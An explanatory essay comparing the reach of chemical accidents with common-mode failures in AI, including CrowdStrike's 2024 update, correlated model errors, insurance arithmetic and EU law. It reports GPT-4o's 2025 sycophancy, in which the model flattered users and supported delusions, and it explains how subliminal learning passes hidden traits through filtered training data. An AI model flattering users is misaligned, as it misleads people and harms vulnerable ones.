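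Direction matters more than distance when people flee a plume. In the chlorine example, the strip where the concentration exceeds the endpoint is only about 260 metres wide at 1 km downwind, so someone in the middle could walk out sideways in about a minute and a half. But people often can't tell where the edge is, and roads may take them along the plume or into a traffic jam inside it.

Evacuation works much better when there is warning. Over the Memorial Day weekend of 2026, 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools in greater Los Angeles had to evacuate because a chemical tank was in danger of exploding, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026). Officials could clear the area because the tank had not yet burst.

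In a sudden leak, going indoors is usually quicker. A closed building slows the gas down, since outside air can only enter through gaps. If the concentration outside stays constant, the concentration inside is:

C_in = C_out × (1 − e^(−nt))

Here n is how many times an hour outside air replaces the air in the building, t is the time in hours, and e is about 2.718. A fairly tight house with its windows shut might have half an air change an hour, and a draughty one might have two. The table gives the indoor concentration when the cloud passes and the total exposure up to then (concentration multiplied by time), both as a share of the outdoor figure.

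| How long the cloud lasts | Tight house: concentration at the end | Tight house: total exposure | Draughty house: concentration at the end | Draughty house: total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 4% | 28% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 12% | 63% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 21% | 86% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 37% | 98% | 75% |

A tight house blocks nearly all the exposure from a toxic cloud that lasts ten minutes. When the cloud lasts two hours, a draughty house blocks only a quarter of the exposure, and people may do better to leave if they have a safe route.

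Gas also stays in the house after the cloud has gone. If walls and furniture absorbed none of it, people who stayed inside with the windows shut until it had all leaked out would have the same total exposure as if they had stood outside throughout. Sheltering still helps, because walls and furniture do absorb some of the gas and because, for gases like chlorine, a low concentration over hours does less harm than a high one over minutes. But people need a second message telling them when to open the windows and go out.

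American officials rely heavily on sheltering. Between 2004 and 2013, accidents at plants in EPA's programme led about 452,000 people to shelter and 39,000 to evacuate, according to the 2016 analysis. Six accidents at one refinery in Texas City account for 257,000 of those who sheltered. Over the ten years, the accidents killed 58 people on site and one member of the public off site, who drove into a cloud of ammonia crossing a highway.

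Those figures fit the idea that distance protects people, but they don't show whether sheltering works better than evacuation. Officials choose different responses for different accidents, and the records don't include how much gas each person avoided or how long people stayed indoors. Some accidents are missing from the records because the plant closed or stopped using the chemical before its next report was due. One of these, in Dalton, Georgia, in 2004, sent 154 people for medical treatment.

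Both measures require institutions to prepare in advance. Deer Park in Texas uses a cartoon turtle called Wally Wise Guy to teach children to shelter. Earthjustice rightly considers this a poor substitute for safer plants, but a child who already knows what to do needs fewer of those 14 minutes to take shelter. Emergency services must also be ready. EPA counted 6,780 facilities, more than half of those with the greater duties under its programme, that depend on local responders instead of responding to releases themselves.

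### Visakhapatnam, 2020

A leak in Visakhapatnam, India, shows what can happen without separation or warning. At about 3 a.m. on 7 May 2020, vapour escaped from a tank of styrene, a liquid used to make plastics, at the LG Polymers plant, which had stood idle during the Covid lockdown. Styrene has to stay cool because warmth makes it evaporate and can start a reaction that produces more heat. The cooling had failed, and the old tank lacked the temperature sensors that would have revealed the problem.

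The vapour spread about 3 km and reached five villages and neighbourhoods. It killed 13 people and made more than 1,000 ill. As at Bhopal, people were asleep when the gas arrived, and a state inquiry found that nobody had sounded the factory's siren. Nearly a day after the leak, police ordered people within 2 km to evacuate in case there was another.

The plant opened in 1961 in the village of R. R. Venkatapuram, on the edge of a growing city. LG Polymers expanded it five times between 2006 and 2018 without federal environmental clearance, which would have included a review of the risk to the surrounding area and how close people lived. The company says officials told it that it didn't need clearance. A former head of India's Central Pollution Control Board says the plant's state permits covered pollution but not the safety of the site. No one has shown that the missing clearance caused the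 leak.

After the leak, the state government ordered the company to ship 13,000 tonnes of material out of the country. Removing it protected the neighbours from a second accident without moving their homes. The homes nearest the tank had been too close for the air to dilute the vapour to a safe level before it reached them. Distance would have protected the people living there only if the authorities had kept homes away from the plant, or if someone had warned them in time to get out of the vapour's path.

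## Chemical harms that travel far from their source

Some chemical accidents cause harm far from the plant. Distance protects people from a gas leak because the tank holds a limited amount, the gas thins out as it travels, and a low enough dose does little harm. Some chemical harms don't meet all three conditions, and a few reach people on other continents. Keeping homes away from factories does little to prevent these harms, so governments and companies have had to use other remedies.

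### The Sandoz fire and the Rhine

On 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz burned down at Schweizerhalle, near Basel in Switzerland. *The Rhine red, the fish dead*, a later review of the disaster, reports that the warehouse held about 1,250 tonnes of pesticides, solvents, dyes and other chemicals, and that the fire destroyed most of them. But 10,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of firefighting water ran off into the Rhine. The water carried up to 30 tonnes of pesticides, according to *The turning point the Sandoz accident*, an account by the ICPR, the international commission that protects the river. That is little more than 2 per cent of the warehouse's contents.

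The smoke polluted the region's air, and chemicals soaked into the soil at the site. The poison travelled much further down the Rhine, killing almost all the eels as far as the Loreley rock in Germany, more than 400 km downstream, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Schweizerhalle a fire sparks action on major accident prevention*. Waterworks as far away as Holland stopped taking drinking water from the river.

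A river dilutes poison far more slowly than open air does. In the earlier chlorine example, the concentration falls about thirtyfold between 1 and 10 km from the source. Riverbanks confine the poison, so it thins mainly as tributaries add water and the slick stretches along the channel. The Rhine carries only about twice as much water at the Dutch border as at Basel. Dilution did eventually limit the harm, since the damage in Holland was mainly to insect larvae and worms.

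Rivers are also slow enough for warnings to be useful. The poison took about four days to travel 400 km, long enough for a waterworks to close its intake. But Sandoz took three days to tell the water companies, and by then the slick had probably travelled about 300 km.

*Rhine running red, fish dead* (Schürmann, 2016) describes how the Swiss authorities responded to the fire with an ordinance on major accidents, and how monitoring of the river's chemistry improved. The Rhine countries also agreed to halve their discharges of 40 dangerous chemicals within ten years. This agreement dealt more with everyday pollution than with accidents, but the fire had created the public pressure for it.

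### What the UNECE Convention requires of states

European governments later made warning their neighbours a treaty duty. UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents*, which states signed in Helsinki in 1992 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers accidents in one country that could harm people or the environment in another. It requires states to do the following:

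- **Identify and notify.** A state must identify the hazardous activities on its territory and make sure that countries an accident could affect know about them, including those still at the planning stage.
- **Consult.** If a neighbour asks, the states must discuss which activities could reasonably cause harm across the border.
- **Prevent.** Under Article 3, which the treaty database InforMEA reproduces, a state must oblige operators to take all measures necessary for safety, and must back this up with laws, regulation and money.
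- **Warn and help.** States must run compatible notification systems so that a warning gets through promptly, and must assist one another after an accident.

The treaty gives a neighbour the right to information and discussion, but not a veto over the plant. It applies only above certain quantities of listed substances and excludes nuclear and military accidents.

According to an illustrated guide by Zoï Environment Network (2018), the treaty may cover a plant within 15 km of a border, depending on what the plant holds. That distance is about right for a gas cloud, since the two chlorine leaks worked out earlier were dangerous to about 2.5 and 13 km. Rivers need a different test, so the treaty also covers certain plants on or near them.

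The Convention took effect in April 2000, eleven weeks after an accident of the kind it was meant for. On 30 January, a dam holding mining waste broke at Baia Mare in northern Romania and released over 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide, according to UNECE's *Cyanide spill in Romania wreaks havoc on the environment* (2000). *Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare Romania* (2000), by UNEP and the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), traces the cyanide through Hungary and Yugoslavia to the Black Sea. The spill was severe mainly for wildlife. Fish died along all the contaminated rivers, but an early OCHA bulletin reported no known human illness or deaths.

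### Gases that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did worldwide damage without any accident. Manufacturers put these gases in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn and are barely toxic, so someone standing next to a leaking fridge was in little danger. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and some for about a century. That is long enough for winds to mix them through the whole atmosphere and carry them up to the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. There, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

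In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in spray cans, would destroy ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported a large loss of ozone each spring over Antarctica, far from where most people had used the cans.

By then the gases had each thinned to less than one part per billion. They could still do harm at that concentration because chlorine is a catalyst. An atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules. The damage depends on the total amount of gas in the atmosphere, so living far from a source makes nobody safer. The release also wasn't limited to the contents of a single tank, since factories kept making more.

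Governments therefore stopped production. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries ended nearly all manufacture of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. This was easier because a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's supply and substitutes were available. Even so, air measurements showed in 2018 that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions later fell. Nobody can collect the gas already in the air, and scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to recover until the 2060s.

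Food chains can make a diluted chemical concentrated again. PFAS are a family of long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers have used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Some of them build up in animals, so a predator can have a much higher concentration than the water its prey lived in. Researchers have found PFAS in polar bears, far from any factory.

### Contaminated cough syrup

Diethylene glycol (DEG) is a poisonous solvent used in antifreeze and brake fluid. It is cheaper than the harmless liquids normally used in syrups, and sometimes ends up in medicines in their place. The body turns it into an acid that damages the kidneys, and small children are especially vulnerable.

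On 21 June 2022, a consignment of children's syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals in Haryana, India, arrived in The Gambia, more than 9,000 km away. Pharmacies around the country sold them for coughs, colds and vomiting. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 5 October The Gambia had recorded acute kidney injury in 82 children, 66 of whom had died. The cases came from six of the country's seven health regions.

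People can tell where a gas leak came from because the injured live around the plant. The Gambian cases were scattered, and the first symptoms looked like ordinary childhood illness. A kidney specialist at the only teaching hospital raised the alarm on 26 July. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the health ministry didn't tell doctors to stop using all of the manufacturer's medicines until 4 October, ten weeks later. Health workers then went from house to house collecting bottles.

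The syrups may not account for all 66 deaths. The ministry attributed 22 directly to them, and in many other cases nobody could establish what the child had taken. But the evidence against the syrups is strong. Tests found DEG in all four products, and Bittaye and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the sick children had taken at least one of them, compared with 6 per cent of healthy children from the same villages. Those percentages rely on what parents remembered months later.

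*Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* (Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues, 2026), a new analysis of the same data, found that 16 of the 53 children who took the syrup, or about 30 per cent, stayed well. The true share is probably higher, because the original study included most of the sick children but only a small sample of the healthy ones.

A second case, in India in 2025, shows how a recall works. A company in Kancheepuram, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, made a batch of Coldrif cough syrup that was nearly half DEG, when the legal limit is 0.1 per cent. Children died about 1,000 km to the north, in the Chhindwara district of Madhya Pradesh, the first in early September. On 2 October Tamil Nadu's laboratory declared a sample from batch SR-13 adulterated. Two days later the Telangana Drugs Control Administration's *Stop Use Notice Regarding Coldrif Syrup* (2025)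 warned people in Telangana against that batch by number, and Maharashtra issued a similar warning on 6 October, according to The Week's *Maharashtra FDA flags Coldrif syrup batch linked to child deaths* (2025).

Inspectors could trace the bottles almost one by one. The Free Press Journal's *MP Cough Syrup Death* (2025) reports that 660 reached the city of Jabalpur and 594 of those went on to Chhindwara. Shops there sold 157 and inspectors seized 425, which leaves 12 unaccounted for. The recall kept most of the batch away from children, but it came a month after the first death. Deaths have since reached 26, according to the Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026). That is roughly one death for every six bottles recorded as sold, though the sales record is incomplete.

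Unlike leaking gas, medicine contaminated with diethylene glycol (DEG) is not diluted as it spreads, so a sealed bottle is as toxic in a village pharmacy as it was at the factory. A recall can still work because the other conditions that keep a gas leak local hold. A batch contains a fixed number of bottles, and traces of DEG below the limit do little harm.

How far a batch of syrup travels depends on who buys it. India's regulator told the World Health Organization (WHO) that none of the contaminated syrups of 2025 had left the country, according to The South First's *WHO warns of regulatory gap as toxic cough syrups kill 21 children*. But the Philippine FDA, relaying a WHO alert, reported that inspectors had found a single batch of another syrup, whose label named a different manufacturer, in Belize, Fiji, Laos, the Maldives and Pakistan.

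Worldwide, 25 known incidents of this kind have killed more than 1,300 people in 90 years, according to an Inter Press Service report on UNODC and WHO's *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025). Other incidents have surely gone unnoticed. But even the lowest count of deaths from the gas at Bhopal is higher, so a harm that can travel anywhere isn't necessarily deadlier than one that stays near its source.

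### The fire at Marl and the shortage of nylon 12

An accident can also affect distant people by cutting off something they need. On 31 March 2012 a fire at Evonik's chemical plant in Marl, Germany, killed two workers, the company announced in *Fire at the CDT plant* (2012). The plant made cyclododecatriene (CDT), an ingredient of the plastic polyamide 12 (nylon 12). This plastic coated the fuel lines of most of the world's passenger cars, according to a supplier association quoted by CHEManager (2012).

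Other manufacturers couldn't easily fill the gap. Automotive World's *Resin crisis exposes supply chain fragility* explains that the world had little spare capacity for CDT, and that some of Evonik's competitors in nylon 12 bought their CDT from Evonik. One large parts supplier wrote to carmakers that some of their factories might well have to interrupt production within weeks, according to CarAdvice's *Resin shortage could disrupt global vehicle production*. The industry held an emergency workshop in Michigan on 23 April. The supplier's warning and the workshop don't show that any assembly line stopped.

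The fire was local, but the resulting shortage hurt carmakers without anything poisonous having to leave the site. Dilution doesn't limit a shortage, whose reach depends on how many customers rely on one source and how quickly they can switch to another. Within weeks, Evonik was offering substitute plastics that didn't need CDT, though carmakers had to test them first. The rebuilt plant was back at full production in less than a year, according to Plastics Technology's *Evonik Resumes Full Production of Nylon 12*. A second large source of CDT would have helped the carmakers a great deal, but a wider buffer zone around Marl would have made no difference to them.

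### Ulrich Beck and hazards without limits

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that such cases had become typical. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of Chernobyl and the Sandoz fire, he claimed that the hazards of modern industry were no longer confined to one place and time. A factory accident used to injure particular people on a particular day, and an insurer could put a price on it. Radiation and persistent chemicals cross borders, may harm people not yet born, and come from so many sources that victims often can't prove who is responsible. Wealth also offers less protection, because rich people breathe the same air as everyone else.

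CFCs fit this description very well, but sudden toxic releases mostly stay near their source, as Bhopal and Visakhapatnam show. Wealth also offered a lot of protection at Bhopal, where the people living beside the fence were mostly poor squatters. Beck himself wrote that extreme poverty and extreme risk attract each other.

His argument about time is stronger, since the accidents at Bhopal and Seveso kept harming people for years. But most of those people had been near the plants, so the lasting harm gives little reason to doubt that distance protects people from a gas cloud.

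Comparisons between AI and chemical plants usually start from Bhopal, an example of the type of chemical harm most limited by distance. People who object that chemical harm is local, unlike AI harm, are therefore comparing one type of chemical failure with one type of AI failure. AI failures can be local too. If a hospital connects a model to its records incorrectly, the mistake harms only that hospital's patients.

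### Contaminated medicines and copied software

Faulty software resembles a bad batch of syrup more than a cloud of gas. Every copy of a version contains the same defect, just as every bottle in the batch contains the same poison. Who gets hurt depends on who uses the product, not on how close they live to the manufacturer. The first cases may also be scattered among people who have no reason to discuss them with each other, as they were in The Gambia.

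One advantage of this sameness is that a single test can expose the fault everywhere. After Tamil Nadu's laboratory tested a sample of Coldrif, officials in other states could act against the whole batch without testing their own bottles. Software is harder to test. Every spoonful of the contaminated syrup contains DEG, but a program may fail only on a particular input, and tests that omit that input will miss the fault in every copy.

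The other big difference is quantity. A factory has to make each bottle, and a child who drinks the syrup uses it up. Once the 660 bottles had reached Jabalpur, the number there could not grow unless someone shipped more. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a faulty copy can go on causing harm until someone repairs or deletes it. But a company that runs the software on its own servers can replace every copy without having to visit anyone.

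## How one fault in an AI model reaches many places at once

A flawed AI model can harm people in many places without breaking into anyone's computers. A company might make a faulty change to a service that all its customers use. Thousands of organisations might run copies of the same flawed model, or a developer might train a new model on a flawed one's output. The harm then spreads because many systems share a defective component. Engineers call this a common fault or common-mode failure, and they had plenty of experience with it before AI.

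### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike sells a security program, the Falcon sensor, that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends the program new configuration files so that it can recognise new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty file, and Windows computers that downloaded it crashed. Many then kept restarting and crashing. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget (2024). That was under 1 per cent of the total, but the crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

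CrowdStrike corrected the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). This protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded the bad version, but those that had crashed couldn't start up to download the repair, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so those that did crash recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

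CrowdStrike checked its files before release, and every customer relied on that one check. But the checking program had a flaw of its own and passed the bad file, as TechTarget explains.

### A change to a central service

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on the company's own servers, so when OpenAI replaces the model there, people get the new version without installing anything.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

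OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view of why the update made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update made several changes, including adding a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This score can reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

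OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy in its tests before release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

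| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Configuration file on customers' computers | Model on OpenAI's servers |
| Reach | About 8.5 million devices | Up to 500 million weekly users |
| From release to correction | 78 minutes | About three days to the new instructions, five to the old model's return |
| Recovery afterwards | Over 97% of all sensors online within six days, about 99% within eleven | No devices to repair |

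The 500 million figure, from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is the number of people who used ChatGPT in a week. Many of them probably never asked about anything where flattery could do harm, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people the flattery harmed.

CrowdStrike found its fault within about an hour because crashed computers are hard to miss, but the repairs took days. OpenAI could repair its service centrally, but needed days to recognise that anything was wrong. A subtler fault could go unnoticed for much longer. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

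### Copies with the same weights

A model can also have a defect from the day of its release, with no later update to alert anyone to it. Because deployed copies share the same weights, if one copy gets a question wrong, the others usually will too. They don't always fail together, because their output is normally partly random. But the copies may be in products from unrelated companies, whose customers don't know they are using the same model. If the model is open-weight, many copies are on machines that the developer can't update.

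In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers measured how much copies of a model share each other's mistakes. They set up a market in which ten agents running the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Such markets can beat individual forecasters because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Here there was little to cancel. Across four families of models, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the copies always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

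effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ ("rho") is the correlation. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.68, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The market's answers were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent for one agent alone.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from several companies reduces this problem, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

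If two models both got a question wrong and picked at random among its three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. In a comparison of 71 models on such questions, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time on average. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

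As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A good trick question will mislead many models, as it would many people, so part of the models' agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. But if thousands of firms rely on those models, the firms will all get the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

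Forecasts from different companies' models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human ratings and similar designs as possible causes. I would expect a high correlation even without these causes.

 

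When something happens that everyone reasonably thought unlikely, all good forecasters err in the same direction, so the figures probably overstate how much the models share a defect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants, with each firm using a model to rank real CVs and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job. In a fuller simulation of the job market, applicants who found work got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

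Shared mistakes also make it riskier to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, especially when the answers come from its own company's models.

### Defects passed on through training

Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, which can pass on the older model's faults. Training a new model to imitate an older one in this way is called distillation.

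OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. While training it, OpenAI had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it trained later models on answers that mentioned the creatures, which made those models more likely to mention them too.

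By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5 on data that mentioned goblins many times. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from other effects of training.

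Goblins are at least easy to search for. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to produce sequences of numbers.
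2. They filter the output to remove any reference to owls.
3. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names owls much more often than before.

Blank and colleagues also suggest how the trait passes from teacher to student. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The instruction to love owls shifts these in a consistent direction, known as a steering vector, and the shift slightly changes which number sequences the teacher writes. Training the student to reproduce those sequences gives it a similar internal shift, which makes it favour owls too. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why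 the trait rarely passes from one to another.

The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in about 50 per cent when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none.

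Other results make the effect harder to dismiss. Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's training service, whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it on seven new tasks. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that traits can survive paraphrasing and even pass through text that contradicts them.

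Most of the evidence suggests that the trait stays within one family of models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no transfer when teacher and student start from different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites one recent exception, in which the trait did transfer when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Researchers planted the trait on purpose in these experiments, so the results don't show how often developers pass on a defect by accident. Developers are most exposed when they train new models on output from their own older ones, or from other versions of the same open-weight model.

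### What a common fault does to the number of losses

Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious loss in any year. On average, 10 firms a year will have one. This average is the same whether the losses are independent or all come from a single fault, but the spread around it is very different.

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a loss in a given year and the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 losses. Suppose instead that the firms buy from five suppliers with 200 customers each, that each supplier has a 1% chance of a fault, and that a fault hits all of that supplier's customers. The number of losses is then 200 times the number of suppliers that fail, and the standard deviation is 200 × √(5 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 45. If all 1,000 firms depend on one component with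 the same chance of a fault, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

| | Independent faults | Five suppliers | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 45 | About 99 |
| Chance of a year with no losses | 0.004% | 95% | 99% |
| Chance of 200 or more losses | Practically zero | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 firms have a loss | Practically zero | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

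Suppose each loss costs $1 million. With independent faults, an insurer that could pay out $20 million would run short less than once in 500 years. With one shared fault, it would owe nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Signing up more firms makes the total of independent losses more predictable relative to its size, but it doesn't help with a shared fault, because the new customers fail along with the old ones. Insurers call losses that tend to occur together correlated losses.

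The five-supplier column assumes that the suppliers fail independently, but the studies of shared mistakes give reason to doubt this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is. If half of each supplier's 1 per cent risk came from a flaw common to all five, all 1,000 firms would have a loss together about once in 200 years, instead of once in 10 billion years.

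Comparing models in pairs can't reveal the risk that they all fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair errs independently. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, an eighth of the time or never, depending on how the errors line up. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and tests 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed together on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. But 17 is a small number, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would look just like failures by every model.

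A wrong answer to a maths problem is also very different from a loss that a firm could claim for. The studies make it doubtful that suppliers fail independently, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how often several suppliers would cause expensive damage in the same year.

### How insurers have responded

Insurers are already limiting what they might have to pay. US state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to apply an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

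Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy's overall limit. Some cyber insurers similarly restrict cover for widespread events, in which a flaw in shared software hits many customers at once. Specialist AI insurers offer cover of up to $25 million or $50 million per customer.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". But correlated losses are only part of the reason insurers exclude AI from their policies. Insurers often can't tell which models their customers use or how carefully customers use them, and they have little past data for setting prices. Some of the largest claims concern copyright rather than a fault that spreads. The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers find AI hard to price, but weaker evidence that a large shared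 fault is likely.

Firms that lose their insurance coverage may also be unable to recover much from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and a fault shared across customers could cost some of them far more.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a public backstop, with the government paying for catastrophic AI losses above an amount that insurers cover themselves. The United States did something similar for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, when private insurers wouldn't take on the whole risk. Britain set up a scheme for terrorism in 1993 after IRA bombings in London.

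The nuclear scheme would need many changes to work for AI. It covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and CSIS treats an accident at one of them as a single localised loss. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms with no common regulator. Someone would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event, and how to divide the cost between the developer and the firms using its model.

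CSIS also argues that AI is harder to insure than ordinary computer systems, because a break-in at one company's ordinary system doesn't automatically spread to other companies with the same software. That is true of many break-ins, but ordinary software can also cause correlated losses. CrowdStrike's update spread automatically, and CSIS itself uses it to illustrate the danger from AI.

### The same defect can do different amounts of harm

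A shared fault may not cause losses at every firm that has it, although the loss arithmetic assumes it does, because firms give a model different instructions and use it for different jobs. A flaw in how a model handles medical doses could be dangerous in a hospital and never come up in a travel agency. Similarly, a model that flatters users can do far more damage by praising a delusion than by praising a poem.

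Settings can also determine whether a defect appears. According to OpenAI, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those that mentioned goblins. In the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, removing the system prompt eliminated most of the trait.

Firms using the same AI model can't rely on different prompts to avoid shared faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by AI models fail on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, and that changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. Switching to another programming language or another model helped more, though programs from the same model still tended to fail together.

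A shared fault can produce a very bad year even if most firms escape it. Suppose the fault now occurs in one year out of ten but harms only a random tenth of the 1,000 firms. Each firm's yearly risk is still 1 per cent, and the expected number of losses is still 10. A bad year brings about 100 losses instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation falls from 99 to about 30. That is much better for an insurer than a fault that hits every firm, but the standard deviation is still nearly ten times what it would be with independent faults.

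### How EU law defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has a legal category, systemic risk, that takes reach into account. For AI systems in general, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). It adds systemic risk for the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition also refers to effects that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer through the companies that build on its model to the people who use their products.

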